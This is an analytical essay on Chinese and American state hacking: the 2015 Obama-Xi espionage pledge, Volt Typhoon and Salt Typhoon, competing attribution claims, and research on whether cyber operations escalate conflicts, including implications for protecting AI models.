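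Xi could make the promise without admitting anything, since China had always said that it opposed commercial hacking. Lawfare warned at the time that the public had heard his pledge only through an interpreter. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, removes most of the doubt about what he pledged, because it has a written clause against taking trade secrets to benefit companies. The clause covers theft by any means and adds that companies as well as states should not use technology illegally for commercial gain.

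Britain made a similar agreement with China in October, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the same principle in November.

### Did the hacking stop?

The best public evidence comes from the security company FireEye, which had bought Mandiant. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed to be in China or to serve Chinese state interests. American organisations suffered 182 of them. More than 70 break-ins were active in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. (A break-in that lasted a year would be active in twelve of these monthly counts, which is why they add up to far more than 262.)

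FireEye stressed that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and credited the agreement with only a small part of it. But the monthly figures are consistent with a larger effect. Activity fell by a little over 40% from April 2014 to July 2015, then by almost 90% from July 2015 to May 2016.

FireEye's data for the last few months are also the least reliable, because hackers of this kind often stay unnoticed for many months. In June 2016 FireEye could not yet have known about some of the break-ins under way. The true fall was probably smaller than the widely reported 90% in two years, cited for example in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

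Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces best explains why the decline in hacking started early. From 2012 Xi cracked down on officers who used state resources for private ends, which would have included soldiers who hacked companies for paying customers. At the end of 2015 he placed the army's cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force, with a clearer military mission. This explanation also fits the fact that FireEye saw less hacking in 25 other countries as well as in the United States, since most of those 25 had no agreement with China.

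Some of the hackers seem to have moved on to other targets. Security researchers quoted by NDTV saw new Chinese espionage against Russian government agencies and technology firms from late 2015, and against targets in India, Japan and South Korea. One group, Mirage, appeared to have stopped attacking American energy companies.

The agreement's effect is hard to separate from that of the sanctions threat, because avoiding sanctions was a large part of what China gained by agreeing. FireEye noticed a further drop in Chinese intrusions in the weeks before Xi's visit, possibly arranged to prevent embarrassment. That drop came before the agreement, which suggests that the pressure mattered at least as much as the agreement itself.

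Chinese hackers may also have become harder to detect. By 2023 they were hiding behind large anonymising networks and using software already on victims' machines, according to Recorded Future (2023). It attributed the change partly to the military reforms and partly to Western exposure of earlier operations. FireEye had found no coordinated change of methods by mid-2016, so better concealment probably explains the later years better than the initial decline. An important exception to the supposed decline was a campaign, later described by US prosecutors, that began in about 2014 and continued throughout the period. It targeted companies that manage computer networks for other businesses, and a hacker who breaks into one such company can reach many of its clients.

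Chinese industrial espionage probably did fall, but by less than it appeared to. Military reform began the decline, the threat of sanctions deepened it, and the agreement let Xi give in without admitting to the espionage.

The hacking of companies never stopped. After September 2015, FireEye saw 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the spring of 2016, three of the groups got into four firms involved in making semiconductors, though FireEye saw no theft there. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. Navigation software can guide a missile or go into a commercial product, and FireEye said it could not classify such a case without knowing who used the data. Even outsiders who observed a break-in therefore could not always tell whether China was breaking the agreement.

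### How the restraint ended

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still hacking American companies to obtain their trade secrets, and in November reported that little had changed. The following month prosecutors charged two Chinese men over the campaign against network-management companies and said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the activity violated China's 2015 commitment. Britain and other allies also criticized China. China's foreign ministry said the United States had fabricated the facts.

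In October 2018 prosecutors charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers over the theft of jet-engine designs, but those charges don't show whether China kept its promise, because the alleged thefts ran from 2010 to May 2015, before Obama and Xi met. The December charges are more relevant because they cover conduct up to 2018. They accuse people linked to the civilian intelligence service, not the army as in the 2014 case. China may have moved the work from one agency to the other, or the civilian hackers may never have paused.

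The American findings were also part of a trade dispute. The Trade Representative had a reason to find continued theft because it was building the legal case for tariffs on Chinese goods, which took effect in July 2018. The tariffs then gave China less reason for restraint, since it faced a large economic penalty anyway. Public evidence does not show whether the hacking increased before relations worsened or because they did.

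### The UN's norms of 2015

In July 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for the use of information technology in peacetime. Under the norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. They should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. They should also protect the supply chain for technology products and report software flaws responsibly.

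These norms limit sabotage much more than espionage. A state can steal any amount of information without breaking the norm on infrastructure, as long as it damages nothing. On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly asked all members to follow the norms. On the same day, hackers caused the first of the Ukrainian blackouts, which cut power to about 225,000 customers. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

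Violations of a norm against damage would be easier to identify than violations of the agreement between Obama and Xi, because a blackout is visible and investigators do not need to know what the attacker meant to do with stolen files. But the norm would give AI projects little protection, because it concerns services to the public, and a data centre training an unreleased model does not yet provide any.

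### Why AI would be harder

In the 2015 agreement, China's leaders promised to give up a kind of espionage they did not value highly. Officers who stole price lists for steel companies were a nuisance to a president trying to bring the army under control. Stealing a frontier model's weights, or the methods behind it, would be worth far more to the state itself, so it would be harder for China's leaders to give up.

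In 2015 Washington also had a strong threat it had not yet used. Since then it has imposed tariffs and, from October 2022, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It now has less left to threaten, though it could offer to lift some of these measures in return for restraint.

The distinction between commercial and security spying is the biggest obstacle. A solar company's accounts aren't needed for national defence, but an AI model can write software for paying customers and search for flaws in a rival's military networks, and a government that stole one could use it for both. Holder said in 2014 that America's economic security was directly linked to its national security, and both governments now treat AI as a matter of national security. Under the American rule, a Chinese agency that took a model to assess or match a military threat would be engaged in ordinary espionage, and an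 American agency could say the same of its own theft.

The two governments could instead agree not to spy on each other's AI companies for any purpose. Such a rule would be clearer, but it would stop them from watching each other's progress, which could make both more fearful. A narrower rule might allow spying but forbid copying model weights. The victim could sometimes detect a breach because the files are large, but it would still have to prove who took them. Neither rule would cover distillation, or an employee who takes secrets to a new job.

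## Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and China's counter-accusations

In 2015, Obama and Xi promised each other that their governments would not steal trade secrets for companies. That promise does not cover the two Chinese hacking campaigns that have most alarmed American officials since then. In the campaign Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, hackers gained lasting access to the networks of American utilities and transport companies, apparently to disrupt their operations in a war. In Salt Typhoon, hackers spied on telephone calls and records. China denies both campaigns and says that American agencies do the same to it.

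These exchanges have become routine. On 26 August 2026 the US government announced that it had seized web domains belonging to a Chinese hacking service. The next day Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the announcement lacked evidence and called the United States the world's largest "hacking empire", the Global Times reported (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

### Volt Typhoon

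Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking allies disclosed Volt Typhoon in May 2023. Microsoft said the group had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted infrastructure on Guam, a US Pacific island with large military bases. According to TRT World's *US, allies, Microsoft allege attacks by China-backed cyber actor*, Microsoft had only "moderate confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

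By February 2024 American agencies had found more break-ins and were more certain of their purpose. They confirmed that hackers had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases keeping access for up to five years, according to TSA (2024), the US Transportation Security Administration. At one water utility the hackers spent nine months moving through the network towards treatment plants and electrical substations, according to IBM's *Are attackers already embedded in U.S. critical infrastructure networks?* In March CISA (2024), the US agency for infrastructure security, and its partners said the group was prepositioning itself for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict.

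Volt Typhoon is hard to spot because it mostly uses programs that are already on the victim's machines, a method known as living off the land. The hackers get in through a flaw in a device exposed to the internet, such as a firewall, and then look for an administrator's password. On Windows networks they have used a built-in maintenance tool to copy the database of every user's scrambled password, which they can crack on their own computers. After that they log in as an employee would. Because they bring in few programs of their own, antivirus software has little to detect, and defenders have to notice that a genuine account is behaving oddly.

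The case for prepositioning rests mainly on the choice of targets and on what the hackers took. Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official under Joe Biden, argued that water systems and power grids have little value to a spy. Robert Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, gave stronger evidence in early 2026. He said that a group closely matching Volt Typhoon had reached the systems that run industrial processes at American utilities, and that what it took there was useful only for causing disruption, according to a news report reposted by SoylentNews. A hacker in a utility's office network might be passing through to another target, but that would not explain well why the hacker studied the industrial controls. Dragos has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection to utilities. The hackers' purpose also remains an inference, since nobody has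 published an attack plan and Volt Typhoon is not known to have caused a blackout.

The latest findings, from October 2026, suggest both espionage and prepositioning. Over three years, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American network operator Lumen, has notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy companies. Others were defence contractors, government bodies and universities with military ties, which hold information worth stealing. The hackers most often targeted Hawaii, California and Texas, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026). All three states host military bases and networks that would support American forces in the Pacific, so the researchers also interpret the pattern as prepositioning.

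AI companies depend on the same infrastructure. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell (2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*) that the grid offers attackers more openings as it expands to keep up with the AI race, and that hackers were probably already waiting inside infrastructure networks. A state with such access could cut the power to a data centre without breaking into the AI company that uses it.

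### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon became public in the autumn of 2024. The hackers had broken into at least eight American telecoms companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. In November the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and information about court-ordered surveillance. American telephone companies must by law be able to carry out wiretaps, and a foreign intelligence service that can read the requests may learn which of its spies the FBI is watching. Neuberger said the hackers had recorded calls of "very senior" political figures, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*.

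In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries described the hackers' method in NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). The hackers targeted routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks, including the large routers at the core of telephone companies' networks. They got in through publicly known flaws, some of them years old, and the agencies had not seen them use previously unknown flaws (zero-days). Once they controlled a router, they could add their own addresses to its list of trusted ones and have it send them a copy of passing traffic. Some of these changes made the hackers' activity appear in the logs to come from inside the network. The agencies said the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence follow people's communications and movements around the world.

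The FBI counted more than 200 American companies among the targets and 80 affected countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025). These totals may cover more than one team, because the agencies said the activity they described only partly overlapped with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. They also said they often still did not know how the hackers had first got in.

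The agencies linked the operations to at least three Chinese companies that supply the army and the Ministry of State Security. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* calls one of them, Sichuan Juxinhe, a likely front for the ministry because it does little visible business.

In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Salt Typhoon had broken into email systems used by staff of several House of Representatives committees, though it was unclear whether the group had read any messages. A Chinese embassy spokesman called this "unfounded speculation and accusations", according to TechRadar's *Congressional staff emails hacked as part of Salt Typhoon campaign*. In March the FBI told Congress that hackers had reached one of the bureau's networks, which held information connected with people under investigation. The American press attributed that break-in to China, according to Antena 3's *Atac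 cibernetic masiv în SUA*, which cites Reuters. In August a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms still had equipment and network connections in the United States despite years of attempts to remove them. One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon servers, according to DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026). That is a reason for suspicion, but internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners don't know what it contains.

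American telephone networks were also poorly defended. The US government had been warned four years before that their weaknesses had created a "perilous" situation, Gallagher (2026) reported in November in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*.

Salt Typhoon is ordinary espionage under the rule that American officials defended in 2015. It is less clear whether Volt Typhoon violates the UN norm on critical infrastructure, because hidden access does no damage until someone uses it.

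### How hijacked routers hide an operation

In 2013 Mandiant traced nearly all the logins it observed to internet addresses in China. Chinese hackers now often route their traffic through other people's equipment, such as home routers, web cameras and office firewalls. Many of these devices are so old that their makers no longer fix their flaws. The traffic passes through several hijacked devices and exits from one near the target, so to the victim it seems to come from a local household or business.

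In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners in nine other countries issued a joint warning about these networks. In *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), the agency says it believes that most China-linked hacking groups now use them, and that several groups could be sharing a single network. Some networks also carry legitimate customers' traffic. A Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, managed one network, called Raptor Train, which infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

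Silent Train, the network that Black Lotus Labs exposed in October 2026, is smaller. Volt Typhoon runs it more carefully and uses it only for its most sensitive work. A session starts from a rented server outside the United States, runs through as many as six machines, and leaves through a device inside the country. The hackers then wipe their tools from the relays. They can build a new chain in under two minutes and use each one for about four hours on average, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Michael Horka, the lead researcher, warned that the team's findings were not a complete count of the group's activity.

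Taking down such a network does not stop its users for long. The FBI disabled an earlier Volt Typhoon network in December 2023, but by then the group had begun building Silent Train.

Covert networks weaken attribution in two ways. Investigators can learn almost nothing from the last address in a chain about who is at the other end. When groups share a network, it is also risky to assume that break-ins through the same servers are the work of the same group. Suppose four groups use a network equally, three to spy and one to prepare sabotage. If a power company finds the network's traffic in its systems, the chance that the intruder is the saboteur is one in four, based on that clue alone. To learn more, the company has to look at what the intruder did inside its systems.

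Investigators can instead pursue the businesses that run the networks. The hacking service that the United States disrupted in August 2026 belonged to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, which the FBI calls a front company. Its system could search for and attack weak points automatically, and on one day in 2024 it processed over two million such tasks. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that hackers used its domains that year in break-ins at three US Department of Energy national laboratories. The Justice Department said the firm's clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and its military, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). A client list is better evidence of state involvement than an internet address, but it does not show which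 client ordered a particular break-in, or whether anyone did.

### China's case against the United States

China first responded to the Volt Typhoon accusations by claiming that American agencies had invented the campaign to win larger budgets and keep their surveillance powers. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center made this case in three reports in 2024. It argued that some of the internet addresses in the case belonged to Dark Power, a criminal ransomware group. The third report said that American intelligence also had a tool called Marble, which can insert Chinese or Russian text into malware to mislead investigators. Marble does exist, and WikiLeaks published it in 2017 as part of a large leak of CIA files.

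In April 2025 China accused individuals of hacking, as American prosecutors had done in 2014. Police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February. The Chinese security company 360, which helped with the investigation, said it had found clues pointing to the NSA's hacking unit and to particular people.

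China made its most serious accusation on 19 October 2025, when the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry said that damage to the centre could have disrupted communications, finance and the power supply. It said the operation began in March 2022, when the NSA used a flaw in a foreign phone's messaging service to steal data from the centre's staff, and that the NSA later entered the centre's network using 42 hacking tools. City News Service's *China Uncovers US Cyberattack Targeting 'Beijing Time' Center* (2025), citing state television, reported that the ministry also alleged the NSA wanted to be able to paralyse the centre.

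The ministry published no proof with its statement, but CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, released a technical report the same day. It lists server addresses and describes three main pieces of malware. One works the same way as DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, and shares much of its code. DanderSpritz's components date from 2012 and 2013, and the newer program's date from 2016 to 2018.

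Lin raised the time centre case again in August 2026 and said Washington had never responded. In the same Global Times report, an unnamed expert accused two more groups of working from the United States. One of them, NightEagle, has allegedly spied on Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI organisations since 2023 and stolen emails from one victim for almost a year. The expert said NightEagle began a sustained campaign against users of large AI models once that industry took off in China. QiAnXin, the Chinese company that first exposed the group in 2025, placed it in North America because it worked between 9 pm and 6 am Beijing time. If the accusation is true, American spies are seeking the same kind of knowledge that Washington accuses China of stealing.

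### Judging both sides by one standard

A convincing accusation includes details that outsiders can check, has support from people with no stake in it, and addresses other explanations. None of the main accusations is strong on all three counts.

| Accusation | Published evidence | Public support from outside the accusing country | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| China runs Volt Typhoon | Hacking methods, targets, network traces | Agencies of four close US allies | Officials infer the purpose |
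| China runs Salt Typhoon | Methods, server addresses, three company names | Agencies of 12 countries, all US partners | Little on how the companies took part |
| The NSA hacked the time centre | Malware analysis, dates, server addresses | None known | Similar code leaked in 2017 |
| The NSA attacked the Winter Games | Attack counts, three names | None known | Nothing public ties the three people to the attacks |
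| The US invented Volt Typhoon | Addresses shared with a criminal group | None known | Unrelated hackers often share addresses |

The claim that Volt Typhoon was invented is the weakest of these. Criminals and state hackers hijack the same badly protected devices, so a shared IP address does not show that they are the same people. Marble also adds little support for the claim, because it disguises malware and Volt Typhoon uses very little malware.

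China's evidence about the time centre deserves more serious attention than it usually gets in the West. Code similarity also helped tie Stuxnet to Duqu, but it is weaker evidence here because hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz in April 2017, and anyone could have studied it afterwards. Some of the newer parts carry dates from before the leak, which would point back to the NSA, but a programmer can fake such dates. The security company Symantec also found that Chinese hackers had used an NSA tool in 2016, before the leak. The NSA still remains the most likely author, since the leak contained mostly finished programs rather than source code, and producing an improved version would have been laborious for an outsider.

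Attackers' working hours should also carry equal weight as evidence for both sides. inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China's lense* (2025) describes an earlier case, at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, in which Chinese investigators found that 98% of the attacks came between 9 am and 4 pm US Eastern time, with none at weekends or on Independence Day. American prosecutors used the same kind of evidence against the Chinese army in 2014.

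Both governments also infer motives from the choice of target. If breaking into a water company suggests sabotage because the company holds few secrets, breaking into an institute that keeps the time could suggest it too. The inference is weaker for the time centre, because it does advanced research of military interest and CNCERT's findings mostly concern stolen data and lasting access. But American prepositioning would be consistent with a 2019 New York Times report that the United States had placed potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid.

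The American accusations have better support, mainly because so many victims and security companies have examined the break-ins. However, almost all of them are American or allied, and outside researchers cannot reproduce some of the best evidence. Black Lotus Labs found Silent Train by watching traffic on the large part of the internet's backbone that Lumen operates. Horka told McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, that the search felt like "a wild goose chase". A researcher in Brazil or India cannot see Lumen's traffic and must rely on the company's account.

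### The Geneva meeting

In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, American and Chinese officials met in secret in Geneva. The Wall Street Journal reported the following April that the Chinese side had linked the intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing US support for Taiwan. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, made the remarks but did not say outright that China was responsible. A former American official called them "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" but said most of the US delegation heard a tacit admission and a warning, in a passage quoted by Schneier (2025), in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The remarks startled the Americans, who were used to hearing Chinese officials blame the campaign on criminals, according to Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure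 Hacks*.

The account comes from one newspaper, which relied on unnamed people, and those it quoted on what the remarks meant were American. China's foreign ministry said the report distorted the facts. Wang may only have meant that a country that arms Taiwan should expect trouble. As a diplomat, he also might not have known what the army's hackers were doing.

If the Americans understood Wang's remark correctly, it could serve China as a deterrent. American officials concluded that the hacking was meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan, SecurityWeek reported. That can work only if Washington believes that China is able and willing to disrupt American infrastructure. The discovery of Volt Typhoon had already provided some evidence that China was able to, and Wang's remark gave Washington a reason to believe it was willing. Because the remark was private and vague,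 it put no American president under public pressure to retaliate.

The threat is also limited because the Americans did not learn which kinds of support for Taiwan would bring an attack, or how severe it would be. China can also lose the access it would need to carry out the threat, since every exposure helps utilities find and remove intruders. The warning evidently did not stop arms sales to Taiwan, since the United States announced about $11 billion of them in December 2025. Only a crisis would show whether it would make an American president hesitate to fight for the island.

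The remark probably worked better as a signal than as a deterrent, because most of the people in the room understood it in the same way. It also reduced trust on both sides. An American official who believes that China admitted in private what it denies in public will give little weight to the next denial, even if it is true. If an American AI company's training run failed for no clear reason, China would struggle to convince American officials that it was not involved. Chinese officials learned that what they say in a secret meeting can appear in an American newspaper four months later.

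## What data, war games and surveys show about cyber escalation

Neither Stuxnet nor the Chinese hacking campaigns led directly to a war. Researchers have studied whether this is typical by counting cyber operations between rival states, surveying the public and running simulated crises. In most of these studies, they found little escalation, meaning a response more severe than the original act or a move from hacking to military force. Almost all of the studies date from before AI could do much hacking on its own.

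### Counting incidents

The best-known count of cyber incidents between pairs of rival states is the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID). Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* announced version 2.0, with 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) gives the number as 429. The dataset counts a whole operation as one incident, even if it includes thousands of separate intrusions.

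The researchers work from news stories and technical reports. For each operation they record the attacker, target, method and aim, and rate its severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for causing mass death. No operation scores above 6. Espionage makes up 61% of the operations. Another 28% are disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic, and about 11% are degradations, which damage or destroy part of the target's systems and so count as sabotage. The target made a political concession in only 2.8% of operations, or about 12 times in two decades.

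Figures on retaliation come from the earlier version 1.5, which covers 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) checked whether the target retaliated by cyber means within a year.

| Type of operation | Number | Drew a cyber response | Responses rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 148 | 41 (28%) | 22 |
| Disruption | 89 | 30 (34%) | 7 |
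| Degradation | 35 | 17 (49%) | 6 |
| All | 272 | 88 (32%) | 35 |

Valeriano and Jensen conclude that states rarely respond more severely than they were attacked, but their data only partly support this. Of the 88 responses, 19 were milder than the original operation, 39 were equally severe and 30 were more severe. Targets therefore escalated after 11% of all operations, but in 34% of the cases where they responded. Of the 30 more severe responses, 17 were only one point higher on the severity scale. The most severe operations rarely led to escalation. Targets responded to 28 of the 67 operations rated 4 or higher, and only one of those responses was more severe than the original operation.

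States ignored espionage more often than sabotage, but when they did respond to it, more than half of the responses rated 4 or higher for severity. Of the 35 operations that drew a response at that level, 25 involved American action against Russian and Chinese hackers. The average response is therefore a poor guide to what a state should expect if the United States catches it stealing AI secrets.

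### What the count misses

Researchers can count only the operations that become public. This matters more for retaliation than for the original attack, because a government that retaliates in secret has no reason to announce it. If researchers learned of only half of all retaliation, the true response rate would be about 65% instead of 32%. But some of the responses they counted may be coincidences, because rivals that hack each other constantly will often do so within a year of any given attack.

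The retaliation figures also leave out non-cyber responses, such as indictments or the sanctions threat that helped bring about the 2015 agreement. The dataset excludes non-state groups, so it omits Israel's May 2019 bombing of a building that Israel said housed Hamas hackers. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which is broader in scope, contains 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024.

The data also have an American slant. US Army Cyber Command helped with version 2.0, and the researchers concede that they cannot remove the resulting bias, although that version includes more American operations than other collections do.

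The finding that cyber operations between rivals seldom lead to armed conflict is much more reliable than any figure for how often states retaliate, because researchers could miss retaliation but not a war.

Findings also depend on how researchers define escalation. Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath (2026), in *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, labelled 33 of 48 eligible cases escalatory. They found more escalation than earlier researchers because they included campaigns that grew more serious while staying below armed conflict. The sample is too small to give a rate for cyber conflict in general, but the study shows that "cyber operations rarely escalate" may mean only that they rarely lead to war.

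### How the public would respond

In a survey experiment, researchers tell randomly chosen groups the same story with one detail changed to see how much that detail matters. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used this method in 2019 to compare cyber attacks with physical attacks that had the same effects. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, the public was less willing to retaliate for the cyber attack. If people cared only about the damage, they should have been about as willing to retaliate in both cases. The Hoover Institution (2020) describes this as a debate between "effects-based" and "means-based" views of what makes a state escalate.

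The reason for the difference is unclear. People do not seem to find cyber attacks less frightening, since *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological reactions. Outside the laboratory, doubt about who carried out an attack may partly explain it. In a survey of 2,025 people described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), support for retaliation fell as intelligence agencies' certainty about the attacker fell. Respondents compared pairs of scenarios, such as one in which agencies were 70% certain that China had attacked the United States and one in which they were 40% certain that Britain had.

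This tolerance has limits. Americans favour harsher retaliation as deaths and economic damage mount.

The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), by Jensen and Valeriano, surveyed about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised an imaginary nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with a rival. The survey had four versions, which varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents had cyber options for responding.

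| Country | Chose to de-escalate | Chose a proportional response | Chose to escalate | Range for "escalate" across the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39% | 51% | 10% | 8–11% |
| Russia | 51% | 33% | 16% | 14–17% |
| Israel | 47% | 47% | 6% | 5–6% |

Nationality made more difference than anything to do with hacking. Jensen and Valeriano also suggest that cyber options made Russians more inclined to de-escalate, but the difference (53% with those options and 49% without) could easily be chance. The number of Americans who chose a show of military force was 110 without cyber options and 66 with them, which suggests that some people will use hacking as a substitute for moving troops.

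These surveys are weak evidence about how presidents and generals would act. The participants first encountered the crisis on a screen, had no secret intelligence and would not face the consequences of their choices. The surveys are better evidence about political pressure. A leader who does not respond to a cyber attack will probably face less anger at home than one who does not respond to an air strike.

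### Crisis games

In war games, people with relevant experience argue with each other. In games that Jensen and David Banks reported in 2016, players were reluctant to use powerful cyber attacks even when a dispute had turned military. Schneider studied games played by American officials between 2011 and 2016. The officials used cyber attacks only after conventional strikes had begun, and they worried that cyber attacks could raise the risk of nuclear war.

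Players were much bolder in a larger series of games. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a game with 580 people in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway and Thailand. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

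The organisers gave some teams an exploit, a way of hacking the neighbour's nuclear command system to prevent it from launching. Other teams learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The remaining teams had both conditions or neither.

The teams that were only vulnerable were cautious, and none of them used nuclear weapons. Many theorists had expected vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous, because they reasoned that a state afraid of losing its weapons will fire them first. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams with only the exploit used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those with both the exploit and the vulnerability. Together these were around nine teams, so the difference between 21% and 11% may mean little, but the difference between having an exploit and having none is harder to dismiss.

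Players had great faith in the exploit. In the invasion scenario, 82% of the teams that had only the exploit used it, as did 92% of the teams that had it and were also vulnerable. About 30% of the teams without the exploit included it in their plans anyway. Of 43 teams that planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied on hacking, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack. Some vulnerable teams created danger in a different way, by letting junior commanders or automatic systems launch a nuclear strike.

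The officials of 2011 to 2016 held back because they thought cyber attacks might lead to nuclear war, while many of the later players attacked because they thought hacking was the less escalatory option. Whether cyber tools lead to restraint therefore depends on what leaders believe about them.

The game has serious limits. Teams had no live opponent, so it did not test how the neighbour would respond to losing control of its missiles. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than any real one is likely to be, to see whether even an extreme cyber weapon would change people's choices. Their percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the overconfidence they found is a reason for concern wherever a government believes it holds a secret advantage.

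### Why states hold back

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber attacks are poor tools for escalation. A government that wants to escalate a crisis needs an attack that is ready at the right moment and has a predictable effect. Access to a network takes months to obtain, can be lost after a software update and usually allows only limited damage. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Lonergan adds that secrecy gives leaders time to calm down, and agrees with Lindsay that leaders would rather keep a good source of intelligence than use it to attack. The book makes an exception for operations that could threaten nuclear command systems.

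Joshua Rovner regards cyber conflict as mainly an intelligence contest. States steal information, try to weaken each other's institutions and set up access for later use, as spies did before computers. Governments have long put up with such behaviour, so they seldom go to war over it. Jensen and Valeriano similarly advise policymakers to treat cyber operations more like espionage than like weapons. This view explains the American reaction to the theft of personnel records in 2015 very well, but it explains the reaction to Volt Typhoon less well because American officials saw that campaign as more than spying. A government might also refuse to treat the theft of an advanced AI model as ordinary spying if it thought the model could shift the balance of power.

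Lennart Maschmeyer attributes the modest results of cyber attacks to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. An attacker who wants more of one usually loses some of the others. Stuxnet's makers kept close control over what it did to the centrifuges, but the operation took years of work and did limited damage. NotPetya, the Russian malware that spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017, did enormous damage, but its makers had very little control over it.

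Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett explain the absence of war differently in their persistence theory. They argue that because networks connect everyone, states are always in contact with their rivals' hackers, and many small intrusions can add up to a large gain. A state that can get what it wants by stealing technology for ten years has little reason to risk a war for it. States therefore settle into a rough understanding that they will compete below the level of armed attack. The three conclude that a state should operate constantly against its rivals instead of waiting to be hit. US Cyber Command adopted a strategy of this kind in 2018.

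Valeriano and Jensen object that China and Russia will see such operations as pre-emptive strikes. They fear that each side will then treat every intrusion, including plain espionage, as preparation for an attack, which is an instance of the cybersecurity dilemma. DCID data cannot settle the dispute, because the latest version ends only two years after the American strategy began.

### When hacking makes a crisis worse

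All these theories draw on a fairly peaceful period. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation, and they describe four possible effects.

- **Pressure release.** In relative peace, hacking gives leaders something to do other than use force. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, attackers flooded Turkish banks and government websites with traffic, and Russia did not respond with military force. In June 2019 the United States answered Iran's downing of an American drone with a cyber operation instead of air strikes.
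- **Spark.** Cyber conflict over increasingly vital matters causes a crisis of its own.
- **Pull out the big guns.** Frequent crises tempt states into bolder cyber attacks, which their rivals are less willing to accept as a way of letting off steam.
- **Escalation inversion.** When war already looks likely, a state may want to attack early, before it loses its access to the enemy's networks. The tool that helped to avoid a war in calmer times then brings it closer.

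Schneider's larger game fits this account. Among teams with only the exploit, 45% used it in the milder first scenario, and far more did when the neighbour invaded. Acton describes further dangers in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*. Malware meant for ordinary military systems could accidentally spread to nuclear ones, or a state could blame its enemy for a third party's intrusion.

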